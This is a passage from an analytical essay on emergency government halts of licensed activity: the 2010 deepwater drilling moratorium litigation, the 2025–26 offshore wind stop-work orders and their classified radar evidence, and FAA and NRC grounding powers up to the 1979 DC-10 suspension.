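Feldman's main objection was that the report dealt with one accident, and he asked whether one dangerous airplane makes all airplanes dangerous. The report made many recommendations for safer equipment and procedures, but he found no analysis of the danger from the 33 other drilling operations and no estimate of how long the new measures would take. Most of the rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion.

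The Department of the Interior's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* gave a fair answer to the firms' point that 27 of 29 rigs had passed inspection. It argued that a pass under the old rules meant little if those rules were inadequate, and Feldman conceded that this might be so.

The government also had evidence about equipment on other rigs. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves meant to seal a well that has gone out of control, and its shear rams are blades that must cut through the drill pipe. In one study, the shear rams on three of six rigs failed to cut their samples at 3,000 pounds per square inch. In a follow-up on 214 pipe samples, 7.5% of attempts below that pressure failed. Feldman found it incomprehensible that these tests could show a problem at 500 feet. He was probably too quick to dismiss them, since unreliable rams would be dangerous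 at any depth. But the department was responsible for connecting the tests to the ban, and Salazar's memorandum did not do so.

Feldman also objected to the 500-foot line. The report's text discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500. The reason for the lower number was that jack-up rigs, which stand on the seabed, can work in up to 500 feet of water and keep their blowout preventers at the surface, where crews can reach them. In deeper water operators must use floating rigs, which the executive summary had recommended stopping. The department explained this only after the firms sued, through an official's sworn statement and an industry presentation from its files.

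This was the weakest of Feldman's objections. Under *State Farm*, a court should uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably make out the agency's reasoning, and the words "floating rigs" indicated that reasoning. The law professor Holly Doremus added, in Legal Planet's *stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision* (2010), that Feldman had cited no evidence that drilling beyond 500 feet was safe. Still, the agency could have avoided the objection by adding one sentence to the notice.

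The department did worse at considering alternatives. Salazar could have stopped each rig only until it met the new safety requirements. The statute and the regulations both allowed such narrow suspensions, but Feldman saw no sign that Salazar had considered any. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court had faulted the road safety agency for the same omission.

Louisiana, which supported the firms, proposed a shorter halt. According to the Department of the Interior's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2010), the state agreed that drillers needed extra safety measures but thought they could carry out enough of them in 30 days. The government's lawyers replied that Salazar had already limited the halt by exempting shallow water and existing production, and by choosing six months when the regulations allowed up to five years. Those choices suggest that he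 gave some weight to the industry's interests, but they do not explain why the order had no test for resuming early, which meant that a rig that met every new requirement in the second month would still have to wait for the sixth.

### The experts who had not agreed

The executive summary also stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the report's recommendations. Five of the seven and three other experts then announced that they disagreed with a blanket moratorium. The draft they had read proposed a six-month pause only on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. An inspector general later found that White House officials had inappropriately changed the report after the review, though Southwick noted that nobody had attributed wrongdoing to the department.

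Feldman called the statement misleading and factually incorrect. He did not treat it as a separate legal ground for the injunction, but wrote that it might raise concern about the honesty of the process behind the report.

The government's lawyers called the disagreement irrelevant because the regulations left the decision to the department, not its reviewers. The experts had also praised the safety findings. The lawyers were largely right on the law, since an agency may reject its advisers' view if it explains why. But the department had implied that the experts supported the ban. A judge who has caught an agency in one misstatement is less likely to give it the benefit of the doubt on other points, and the department needed that for both the depth line and the length of the halt.

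### How much deference an emergency earns

The Department of the Interior argued that judges should demand less from an agency responding to a disaster. It cited rulings in which courts had upheld emergency or interim measures despite incomplete data. In one, a federal appeals court accepted an Agriculture Department rule because it was temporary and urgent, even though the agency had not clearly stated its basis. Interior also argued that no law required formal findings before a suspension, so a court should look for the reasons in the whole administrative record, which Interior was still compiling.

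Feldman relied on the ordinary rule against after-the-fact explanations and did not discuss the emergency rulings. That omission left a gap in his opinion, because officials who act five weeks after a blowout, with the well still flowing, cannot analyze the risks as fully as they would for a rule that took two years. But lack of time is a weaker excuse for failing to explain the 500-foot line than for lacking data, because the department already knew why it had chosen that depth.

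The Interior Department's lawyers had a better argument for stopping every operator. The spill had tied up much of the country's emergency response capacity, and a second deepwater blowout could have overwhelmed it. This justifies stopping even the safest operator, because any accident does more damage when nobody is free to respond. Judge Feldman mentioned the point briefly and called the strain on the department's resources a disturbing admission. An agency that wants to halt a whole class of activity would do well to state such a reason in the order itself, because the reason doesn't depend on showing that each firm is dangerous.

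### Predicted and actual losses

To win an injunction, the firms also had to show irreparable harm. They claimed that the moratorium threatened the survival of the Gulf's deepwater industry. In response, the government's lawyers cited a statement Hornbeck had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on June 4, three days before it sued. Hornbeck had told investors that 21 of the 55 vessels in its newer fleet supported deepwater drilling in the Gulf, that this work brought in roughly 35% of its revenue, and that it was "reasonably optimistic" about finding other business. Five of the 21 vessels were working on the oil spill cleanup. The firms' only concrete losses so far were three cancelled vessel contracts and one customer who intended to end a contract with Hornbeck.

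Feldman thought it only a matter of time before more jobs and businesses suffered, but both sides' main figures were poor measures of how many would. He cited an estimate of 150,000 jobs directly related to offshore operations, which covers the whole industry, including the production that continued. The government said the halt affected less than 1% of the Gulf's structures, dividing 33 drilling operations by about 3,600 structures. That total includes platforms pumping oil from finished wells, and the calculation leaves out every new well that firms could not start.

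The best evidence of the moratorium's early effects is a *New York Times* article of August 24, 2010, which Drew quotes. It reported that only two of the 33 rigs had left the Gulf and that unemployment claims linked to the oil industry along the coast were in the hundreds, not the thousands. It also reported that Gulf oil production was down because of the halt and that forecasters expected it to recover in later years. The counts of rigs and claims probably understate the eventual losses, because companies were still waiting to see how long the moratorium would last before they cut staff, and unemployment claims miss people who kept their jobs on shorter hours. By February 2011, the drilling contractor Ensco had moved some of its rigs elsewhere in the world.

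Drew suggests that the early court victory may have persuaded oil companies to stay. That is possible, but the newspaper's explanation was that they were waiting, which they might have done without a lawsuit. She also rightly criticizes Feldman for considering mainly the economic harm to the public. He began his opinion by describing the deaths, the fouled coast and the closed fisheries, but barely considered the harm from a second spill when he weighed the public interest. Her complaint that he failed to cite *Chevron* is weaker, because that case concerned the meaning of statutes and Feldman ruled on the department's reasons.

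### An injunction that restarted no drilling

On the day he lost, Salazar announced that he would appeal and would issue a new order within days. His department told its employees not to enforce the old order and notified the operators of the 33 wells in writing that it had no legal effect for the moment, but did not send the same notice to the rest of the industry. At a meeting in Washington six days after the ruling, someone asked whether deepwater drilling could resume. An assistant secretary replied that the department intended to issue a second moratorium. One industry executive took this to mean that restarting would waste money.

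The government meanwhile asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, to suspend the injunction. Two of the three judges refused in a July 8 order, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). They wrote that Salazar had not shown that anyone was likely to drill during the appeal, and invited him to ask again if a rig was about to start. Doremus wrote on Legal Planet that this reasoning was as odd as Feldman's.

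The majority was right that a government does not need emergency protection from drilling that nobody plans to do. But one likely reason nobody planned to drill was that Salazar had promised to halt drilling again, so the firms stayed idle even though they had won the motion. The government might well get its stay today, because courts now tend to find harm whenever a judge blocks a federal policy.

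Judge James Dennis, the third member of the panel, would have let the moratorium take effect again and promised to give his reasons later. He wrote at length in September, but about the court's duty to decide the case, not about how much deference officials deserve after a disaster. He came closest to discussing deference when he remarked that the blowout had raised grave concerns about dangers that people had not recognized before and perhaps could not yet remedy.

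### The second moratorium and the abandoned appeal

On July 12, Salazar withdrew the May order and issued a replacement, which Southwick described as the same "in scope and substance". Salazar's lawyers immediately argued that the dispute over the first order was moot. The Fifth Circuit asked Feldman for findings on how the two orders differed. On September 1, he held that the lawsuit was not moot, relying on the voluntary-cessation rule, under which a defendant cannot end a case by stopping conduct that it may well repeat.

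The Fifth Circuit nevertheless dismissed the government's appeal in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* on September 29, 2010. The majority reasoned that the appeal concerned only an injunction against an order that no longer existed, so any opinion on it would be advisory. The broader lawsuit could continue before Feldman.

Dennis dissented because he thought the dispute fell within several exceptions to mootness, including the one for short-lived actions that an agency can repeat before a court has time to review them. He also argued that judges decide an APA case as a question of law, using the agency's record. The Fifth Circuit already had almost 4,000 pages of record, so in his view it could have ruled on the May order at once, without waiting for a trial that would add nothing.

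Dennis's last argument was about whether Salazar could replace the order. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let a transport regulator reconsider a decision while it was under challenge, partly because the regulator had not put the new decision into effect in the meantime. Dennis concluded that Salazar could prepare a second moratorium but could not use it to stop the court from reviewing the first.

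The majority's position is easier to defend on the narrow question of what the parties had appealed, but Dennis was more realistic about temporary halts. If an agency can moot an appeal by reissuing its order, and the new order expires before the next appeal, an appeals court might never review either one. Dennis had sided with Salazar on the stay, so his wish for a ruling was not an attempt to help the oil industry.

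### The contempt ruling

Salazar lifted the second moratorium on October 12, a few weeks early. The firms then asked for their legal fees and argued that the government had defied the injunction. Feldman agreed on February 2, 2011, and held the department in civil contempt. According to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), he objected that officials had acted without first asking him to send the matter back to the department, had repeatedly declared that they would restore the moratorium, and had told operators to expect a new one. He later approved about $530,000 in fees and costs.

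The Fifth Circuit reversed Feldman 2–1 in November 2012. In April 2013, it replaced that opinion with a revised one that reached the same result. In the revised opinion, Southwick agreed that the department had set out at once to avoid the injunction's effect. But contempt requires clear and convincing proof that someone violated a definite command, and Feldman had prohibited only enforcing the May memorandum and the notice that carried it out. He had not barred a new moratorium, or even an identical one. He had also accepted that the second moratorium alone was not a clear violation.

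Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod dissented both times. She thought the majority read the injunction too narrowly and that its reading would encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders. A commentator in Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) accused her and Feldman of activism and a lack of respect for the executive branch. The Supreme Court declined to hear the firms' appeal in December 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013).

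Southwick suggested that a more broadly worded injunction would have given the firms a stronger contempt case. A firm ordered to halt work should probably ask for one, but a judge has good reason to hesitate, because an injunction against any similar order would deny the agency its usual chance to try again with better reasons.

### Permits that nobody decided

Drilling did not resume when the second moratorium ended. Companies still needed a permit for each well, and for months the department decided almost no deepwater applications. Ensco, whose customers had contracted for its rigs, asked Feldman to order the department to decide five of the applications.

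In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Judge Feldman compared the delays with past practice. Before the spill, the regulator had taken about two weeks on average to process a permit. The five applications had been pending for four to nine months, and for at least four months even excluding the time under the moratoria. The government replied that new regulations and strained resources made delay unavoidable, and that it had returned four of the applications for corrections. One applicant, Cobalt, swore that it had heard of no deficiencies. Cobalt said the regulator had told it only that its application would go to the back of the queue because Ensco had sublet the rig for work in French Guiana.

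The APA lets a court compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires the agency to take that specific action. Even then, the court cannot dictate what the agency decides. Judge Feldman refused an injunction in January 2011 because he doubted that he could set a deadline. On February 17 he changed his mind and gave the department 30 days to decide all five applications.

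Feldman took the 30-day deadline from the drilling statute's neighbouring provision on approving exploration plans. The provision on drilling permits has no deadline. The government argued that Congress had omitted one on purpose, and many judges would find that persuasive because Congress did set one for exploration plans. Feldman relied instead on the statute's general policy of "expeditious" development and on the two weeks that permits used to take.

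Feldman also had to distinguish a federal appeals court ruling about generic drugs. That court had declined to speed up one company's application at the Food and Drug Administration because every other applicant would then have waited longer. Feldman wrote in *Ensco* that the drilling regulator had only "an untended pile", so there was no moving queue to disturb.

The ruling shows how a court can review a halt that an agency never formally ordered. Ensco could point to individual applications and a normal processing time, so the judge could measure the delay. A firm whose regulator has never processed a similar application would find it much harder to provide such a benchmark. Even a successful suit only forces the agency to decide, and the department could have complied with Feldman's order by refusing all five permits.

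### What the second order repaired

The July order came with a longer explanation and a larger administrative record. The department cited 618 new documents totaling more than 6,000 pages. According to Drew, the revised moratorium might allow drilling to resume if companies met stricter safety standards, which was closer to the individual approach that Feldman had found missing in June.

Feldman doubted that the department had really reconsidered, because documents available before May 28 had anticipated nearly every statement in the July order. But the overlap also helps the government. If the department already had most of the evidence in May, it could have properly justified the first moratorium with a few more days of drafting.

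No court decided whether the July moratorium was lawful. Hornbeck's complaint concerned only the May order, so Feldman could not rule on the July one in that case. Ensco and the state of Texas separately challenged the July order, but Salazar lifted it before either challenge produced a judgment on that question. Hornbeck then agreed to dismiss its suit, so there was no final judgment on the May order either.

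Hornbeck had also argued that the drilling statute did not allow a six-month halt on all deepwater drilling. Feldman did not rule on that claim, because the department's poor explanation was enough for an injunction. A fuller explanation could not have fixed a lack of statutory authority, and Southwick wrote that the contempt case would have been very different if Feldman had blocked the May order on that ground.

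## Stopping approved projects on secret evidence: the offshore wind orders

Fifteen years after the drilling moratorium, the Interior Department used the same statute, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, to stop construction of offshore wind farms. This time it sent orders to specific projects it had already approved, and the government kept its main evidence classified for five of them. Judges blocked every order that a developer challenged, and the government appealed none of those rulings.

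### From a permitting freeze to stop-work orders

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that closed federal waters to new wind leases and froze new permits. He also ordered agencies to review whether they could terminate existing leases. In December 2025, Judge Patti Saris of the federal trial court in Massachusetts struck down the permitting freeze as arbitrary and capricious, in a suit by 17 states and Washington, D.C. The government appealed but then dropped the appeal, and the appeals court dismissed the case in June 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Drops Effort to Halt Wind Energy Projects Across the US*.

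The freeze did not stop projects that already had permits. In April 2025 the administration ordered one of these, Empire Wind off Long Island, to stop work. It lifted the order in May without any litigation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders For Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026).

On August 22, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the Interior agency that approves offshore wind farms, ordered Revolution Wind to stop. The $6.2 billion project off Rhode Island, half-owned by the Danish company Ørsted, was about 80% complete. BOEM said it was reviewing concerns about national security and interference with other uses of the sea. It did not accuse the company of breaking any law or permit condition.

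The legal basis for this order was doubtful. BOEM cited a section of the statute and a regulation. According to Revolution Wind's *Supplemental Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), these provisions set out what the agency must weigh when it decides on a project and do not let it halt work in progress. The order also contained almost no facts. The government's security claim turned out to concern electromagnetic emissions from the project's power cable, according to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*.

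Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., granted a preliminary injunction on September 22. WBUR's *Judge says construction of large offshore wind farm near Rhode Island can* quotes him calling the halt the "height of arbitrary and capricious action" because officials had made no factual findings and given no reasons. In 2010 the department had at least published a safety report before it stopped the rigs. The government did not appeal by its November 21 deadline, the fishing news site Saving Seafood (2025) reported.

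### Five orders in one day

On December 22, BOEM ordered all five wind farms then under construction in federal waters to suspend work for 90 days and said it might extend the halt. This time it relied on a regulation that does provide for suspensions, 30 C.F.R. 585.417(b), and it had a reason, a new classified Defense Department report on radar interference. Lamberth later accepted that BOEM may suspend a project for legitimate national security reasons, so the dispute was mostly about whether the report justified these halts.

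All five developers sued and had preliminary injunctions by February 2, 2026, six weeks after the orders. The table also includes the August order to Revolution Wind.

| Project | Share built | Reason given | Court | Judge | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind (August order) | 80% | Unspecified security concerns; other uses of the sea | Washington, D.C. | Lamberth | Sept. 22, 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
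| Revolution Wind (December order) | 87% | Classified report on radar | Washington, D.C. | Lamberth | Jan. 12, 2026 | Preliminary injunction |
| Empire Wind | 60% | Same | Washington, D.C. | Carl Nichols | Jan. 15, 2026 | Preliminary injunction |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Due to finish in late 2026 | Same | Eastern Virginia | Jamar Walker | Jan. 16, 2026 | Preliminary injunction, after an earlier emergency request failed |
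| Vineyard Wind 1 | 95% | Same | Massachusetts | Brian Murphy | Jan. 27, 2026 | Preliminary injunction |
| Sunrise Wind | Nearly half | Same | Washington, D.C. | Lamberth | Feb. 2, 2026 | Preliminary injunction |

Lamberth explained his rulings from the bench and Nichols gave his reasons on a telephone call, so the decisions give other courts little written reasoning to follow. The judges' agreement is more impressive, because Ronald Reagan appointed Lamberth, Trump appointed Nichols, and Joe Biden appointed Walker and Murphy.

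### A risk from operation, a halt to construction

In its brief in the Revolution Wind case, the government cited an updated Defense Department assessment of the risks that rotating turbines pose to military radar, operations and readiness, according to the National Wildlife Federation (2026), a conservation group that supports the projects. That assessment was a poor basis for an order to stop construction, because half-built turbines do not rotate. The government let completed turbines keep running while it stopped construction, and the courts pointed out this mismatch, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts*.

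A construction halt could still make sense if each extra turbine increased the interference, or if a remedy were cheaper to install before a tower went up. Officials would have had to make and support that argument. According to KIOS's *Offshore wind developer prevails in U.S. court* (2026), Lamberth said the government had not explained why it needed a complete stop while it considered ways to reduce the risk.

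According to Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026), he also limited BOEM's power to suspend projects on security grounds to emergencies and to "demonstrated findings of particularized harm" that only a total stop could avert. This standard is stricter than *State Farm* and closer to the European proportionality test. Other judges may not adopt it, since Lamberth stated it orally at a preliminary stage.

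BOEM sent Revolution Wind and Sunrise Wind substantially the same order, though Revolution Wind was nearly finished and Sunrise Wind was less than half built. This made it harder to show harm specific to either project. All five orders were based on one general concern, which makes them closer to a moratorium than to individual orders, and BOEM had not explained why every project needed the same treatment.

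The department also had to explain why it had changed its position. The Defense Department had cleared all five projects during permitting, according to The Maritime Executive's *Revolution Wind Receives Court Injunction Against Trump’s Stop-Work Order* (2026). Revolution Wind's review took more than nine years and ended with the agreement of 15 federal and state agencies. When opponents sued over the approval, government lawyers defended it and argued that a developer who has followed the rules "should be able to rely on its permits".

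Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that reverses itself need not prove that its new position is better, but it must acknowledge the change and take account of people who relied on the old position. New intelligence could justify a reversal, because a 2023 clearance cannot cover a problem that analysts discovered in 2025. However, the December orders did not identify what was new.

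### The argument for deference

The government's best argument was that judges are badly placed to assess military risk. BOEM's lawyers said that national security was paramount, the statute gave the agency broad discretion, and a court should not second-guess a classified assessment at the preliminary stage. A judge cannot test a radar model in a week of briefing. If the judge wrongly allows construction, the military may fail to detect an aircraft or missile in time, whereas a mistaken 90-day pause mainly costs money. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the Navy in *Winter*.

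Lamberth responded to this argument by reading the report himself. He suggested that the concerns were less serious than the administration had claimed, and ruled that the new information did not sufficiently explain the decision to stop work entirely. Three weeks later, he ruled for Sunrise Wind, relying on the same reasoning and on the other judges' decisions.

Walker was more cautious at first. Dominion Energy, the Virginia project's developer, failed to get a temporary restraining order (a short emergency injunction) and had to wait for a full hearing. The court ordered the government to give details supporting its radar claims. Walker then found that the evidence showed neither an imminent security risk nor a need to stop work.

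In Massachusetts, Murphy found that the department had failed to "adequately explain or justify the decision to halt construction", as Electrek (2026) reported. Nichols concluded that Empire Wind was likely to succeed in showing that the government had acted arbitrarily.

These rulings leave the government considerable discretion. The government had not shown why radar interference required builders to stop work, so the judges did not need to find that turbines are harmless to radar. Lamberth and Walker examined the security assessment most closely, and an appeals court might have objected to that part of their reasoning. But it would have found it harder to uphold an order that let the turbines behind the stated risk keep running.

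### Evidence that only the judge can read

The government gave Lamberth its classified material on January 10, two days before the hearing, for *ex parte*, *in camera* review, in which the judge reads the evidence in private and the other side never sees it. Janice Schneider, Revolution Wind's lawyer, told him that the company had experts with security clearances, but that the government had not shared more with them or provided an unclassified summary.

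When the government relies on secret evidence, the firm cannot rebut what it has not seen, and the judge must look for errors without help from an opposing expert. The federal appeals court in Washington faced this problem in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), after President Barack Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm sites near a Navy training area in Oregon. The court held that due process entitled the company to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The offshore wind developers sought somewhat more, proposing that their experts with security clearances also see the classified evidence.

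Secrecy probably hurt the government more than the firms in the offshore wind cases. The public orders gave almost no reasons for the halts, so the government relied on the secret report to provide them. The judges who read the report did not find that it justified the halts, according to *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration’s Offshore Wind Freeze* by NRDC, an environmental group that campaigns for offshore wind. Nobody outside the government and the courts can check whether the judges read the report correctly. A firm facing a more alarming report could lose its case without learning why.

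Officials said they had learned of the new information in November, but they did not act on it until December 22. Lamberth took this delay as a sign that there was no emergency, a point he could make without discussing the report's contents. The delay alone is weak evidence, because an agency may need several weeks to study a technical report, and judges should not encourage officials to act before they have done so. But it left BOEM with little excuse for giving the developers no warning. The developers argued that BOEM's regulations and the leases required notice, and the courts shared that concern.

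### Pretext

Judges normally accept an agency's stated reason as its real one, unless the evidence shows that it was a pretext and officials acted for a different reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation appeared contrived.

The wind developers had unusually direct evidence of a motive other than national security. Three days before the January hearing on Revolution Wind, Trump told oil executives that wind farms lose money, spoil the landscape and kill birds, and said, "We will not approve any windmills in this country." Lamberth pointed to press interviews in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum discussed offshore wind's costs and effects on wildlife rather than security. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports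 that some judges suggested the government was not making its claim in good faith.

These remarks prove hostility to wind power, but an official who dislikes wind farms can still receive a genuine warning about radar. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite hostile statements by the President who ordered them, because a legitimate security aim could plausibly explain the restrictions. That ruling concerned a constitutional claim of religious discrimination, so it does not settle what counts as pretext under the APA.

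The judges could block the wind orders without deciding what motivated them, because the government's explanation was inadequate regardless. The remarks probably mattered mainly because they made the judges less willing to fill gaps in that explanation, much as the misstatement about expert reviewers had damaged the department's credibility in 2010.

### Daily losses and a ship that had to leave

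Revolution Wind's owners had spent or committed more than $5 billion by December. The company estimated that the new halt would cost at least $1.44 million a day, or about $130 million over 90 days. If the delay led to cancellation, it expected to pay over $1 billion for breaking contracts and lose more than $6 billion in total. In September, Lamberth had found irreparable harm when the reported loss was at least $2.3 million a day.

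The tight installation schedule made the daily figures more serious. Few ships can install offshore turbines, and operators book them far ahead. Revolution Wind's ship had to leave for other projects on February 22, and the company needed at least 41 days to install its last seven turbines. Exactly 41 days remained when Lamberth ruled on January 12. The suspension would have lasted until March 22, four weeks after the ship's departure. A late finish could also have breached the company's contract to supply power to Rhode Island.

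Equinor, the Norwegian developer of Empire Wind, similarly told the court that it might have to cancel the project if work could not proceed at once. A large structure was about to arrive, and the company said it would be difficult to store and install later.

Later events suggest that missing the February date was less dangerous than Revolution Wind had feared. The project survived even though it installed its last turbine only in September 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. But an injunction had let other work continue, and the project began delivering power in March. A longer halt could have been worse, and the halt caused daily losses whether or not the prediction about the ship was right.

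A nearly finished project can readily show irreparable harm, because its owner has spent most of the money and earned almost nothing. But Sunrise Wind also won when it was less than half built. The public interest did not clearly favor the government, since New England's grid operator had warned after the August order that delaying Revolution Wind would increase risks to the power supply.

### No appeal, and an attempt to reopen the permits

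Burgum said "Absolutely we are" when asked in February 2026 whether the administration would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration to Appeal Offshore Wind Farm Rulings* (2026). But the government let the deadline to appeal the Revolution Wind injunction pass in March. Storrow and Brugger (2026), in *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind*, linked this to talks in Congress on speeding up permits, which an appeal would have jeopardized. Grist reported that the last of the five appeal deadlines lapsed in April.

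The government did not appeal, so no appeals court has reviewed how the judges handled the classified report. That decision is weak evidence that the government expected to lose, because the negotiations in Congress could also explain it. The lawsuits could continue after the preliminary injunctions, but no court appears to have issued a final judgment on the stop-work orders by early December 2026.

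The government has also tried to reopen the projects' approvals. On October 9, 2026, it asked a court to send Revolution Wind's 2023 approval back to the Interior Department for another review. It made the request in a lawsuit by Green Oceans, a group that opposes the wind farm, and cited expected harm to fisheries, scenery and scientific research instead of the radar problem. It has made similar requests for projects off Maryland and Massachusetts. In August, a judge granted a similar request for Atlantic Shores, a stalled project off New Jersey, according to the Associated Press' *Trump again targets offshore wind, risking deal to speed approvals*.

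A request of this kind does not itself stop construction, so a developer may struggle to challenge it early. US Wind, which plans the Maryland project, asked for an injunction to protect its permit before the department had revoked it. Judge Stephanie Gallagher ruled that the company had to wait until the department acted, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Remand Second Offshore Wind Approval*.

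The administration has also agreed to $4 billion in buyout settlements with offshore wind companies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Renews Battle to Upend US Offshore Wind-Farm Developments* (2026). Revolution Wind reached full capacity in October, but few new projects are likely to follow it soon. The research firm BloombergNEF now expects 5.9 gigawatts of American offshore wind by 2035, down from the 39 gigawatts it forecast before Trump returned to office (Gallucci, *Third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*). The stop-work orders can explain only part of that fall, because the government also froze leasing and repealed tax credits for clean energy.

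## Ordering a licence holder to stop: aircraft groundings and reactor shutdowns

Airlines and nuclear power companies need federal licences to operate, and the agencies that issue those licences can stop them within hours. The agencies have often done so before investigators knew what had gone wrong. A licence does not by itself make a halt lawful, since offshore wind developers also held federal approvals and judges blocked the orders against them. But the best-known aviation and nuclear orders mostly survived, and the clearest defeat for a regulator involved aircraft registered in other countries.

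### How an immediately effective order works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design, an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design, and a separate certificate for each airline. It can therefore ground a fleet in several ways, which differ mainly in who reviews the decision.

One way the FAA can ground aircraft is by issuing an emergency order under Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Section 44701 requires the FAA Administrator to set minimum safety standards, and section 40113 authorizes him to issue orders to carry out his duties. Under section 46105(c), an order can take effect at once if he determines that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. He doesn't have to hear from anyone first, but he must promptly begin a proceeding about the emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to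 petition a federal appeals court for review.

The FAA can instead suspend a certificate. Except in an emergency, the U.S. Code entitles the holder to answer the charges first. The holder can also appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under *49 USC 44709*, an appeal normally puts the order on hold, but an emergency order stays in force.

In 2000 Congress let certificate holders ask the NTSB to review whether an emergency existed. *The “Hoover Dam”*, published on the aviation news site AVweb, reported that 24 airmen requested this review in the first six months and none won a stay. The NTSB's judges had to assume the FAA's factual allegations were true, so a pilot could argue only that those facts did not amount to an emergency.

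The third way is an airworthiness directive, a rule that requires owners of a particular aircraft type to inspect or repair their aircraft. A directive that requires this before the next flight grounds the aircraft.

Courts have allowed the FAA to act against a company before giving it a hearing. In January 1974, an aircraft owned by Air East, a small air taxi company, crashed at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, killing 12 people. The FAA revoked the company's certificate without notice or a prior hearing. According to the case note *Certificates-Emergency Revocation*, a federal appeals court held in 1975 that the FAA's emergency power was not unconstitutionally vague and did not violate due process.

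For reactors, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issue orders to protect health, and suspend a licence on grounds that would have justified refusing it. A senior staff official usually signs the order. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, requires the order to describe a violation, a "potentially hazardous" condition or other facts that justify the action. The order can take effect immediately only if the NRC also finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful.

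If the NRC orders a reactor to shut down on March 1, the company normally has until March 21 to answer under oath and demand a hearing, which the NRC must then conduct quickly. The company can also immediately ask the presiding officer to cancel the order's immediate effect, and the staff has five days to respond. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering that request. If the company wins, the reactor still stays shut until the NRC's commissioners review the decision. If the company loses, the ruling is final and the company can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

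The company must first produce evidence that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that there is "adequate evidence" for the order and for its immediate effect. The NRC amended the rule to clarify this division of the burden (NRC, 2015). Adequate evidence is much less than proof that an accident is likely, so the agency can act on a well-founded concern.

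### The DC-10 and the lawsuits on both sides

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. All 271 people on board died. The break cut hydraulic and electrical lines, so slats on the front of the left wing retracted. The crew slowed down, as they would after an ordinary engine failure, and the damaged wing stalled.

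The FAA tried milder measures first. On May 28 it told airlines to inspect the pylon mounts. A day later it required a more thorough inspection and grounded US-registered DC-10s until airlines had carried it out. Investigators then noticed that some mechanics had been removing the engine and pylon as one piece with a forklift, although the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended taking the engine off first. An error of a fraction of an inch when putting them back could crack the mount. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that the safety board suspected airlines had used this shortcut during the inspections, which may have caused new damage. On June 4 the FAA ordered another inspection of aircraft from which mechanics had removed engines and pylons.

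The next evening, the agency confirmed cracks in two American Airlines aircraft that the first inspections had missed. At 2:20 a.m. on June 6, Administrator Langhorne Bond decided to suspend the type certificate. The suspension grounded 138 aircraft at eight US airlines, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

In his order, which NTSB (1979) reprinted in its accident report, Bond wrote that the DC-10 "may not meet" the FAA's certification criteria, and that an audit had raised doubts about the pylon in particular. He did not claim that the aircraft was unsafe. The criteria require the manufacturer to show either that the main structure can withstand the repeated loads of normal service or that the aircraft could survive the failure of a single main part. Because his reason was doubt about compliance, the suspension would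 last until the Administrator found that the DC-10 met the criteria.

McDonnell Douglas called the order "extreme and unwarranted". Airlines also thought it too broad, because inspectors had found cracks only on the series 10 version. Air New Zealand, which flew the series 30, wanted that version back in service. The FAA replied that the versions had enough in common to justify grounding them all, and a company spokesman conceded that the mounts were "essentially the same", according to the New Zealand newspaper report *DC10 pylons 'the same'*. In the 2010 drilling case, Judge Feldman asked whether one dangerous airplane makes all airplanes dangerous. It is reasonable to ground all the airplanes that share a suspect part until someone has checked it.

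An airline passengers' association had meanwhile sued the FAA for doing too little. Time reported that one judge deferred to the agency but another, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the aircraft grounded. *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* reported that under his order, airlines would have to wait 24 hours after the FAA lifted its suspension before flying the planes again.

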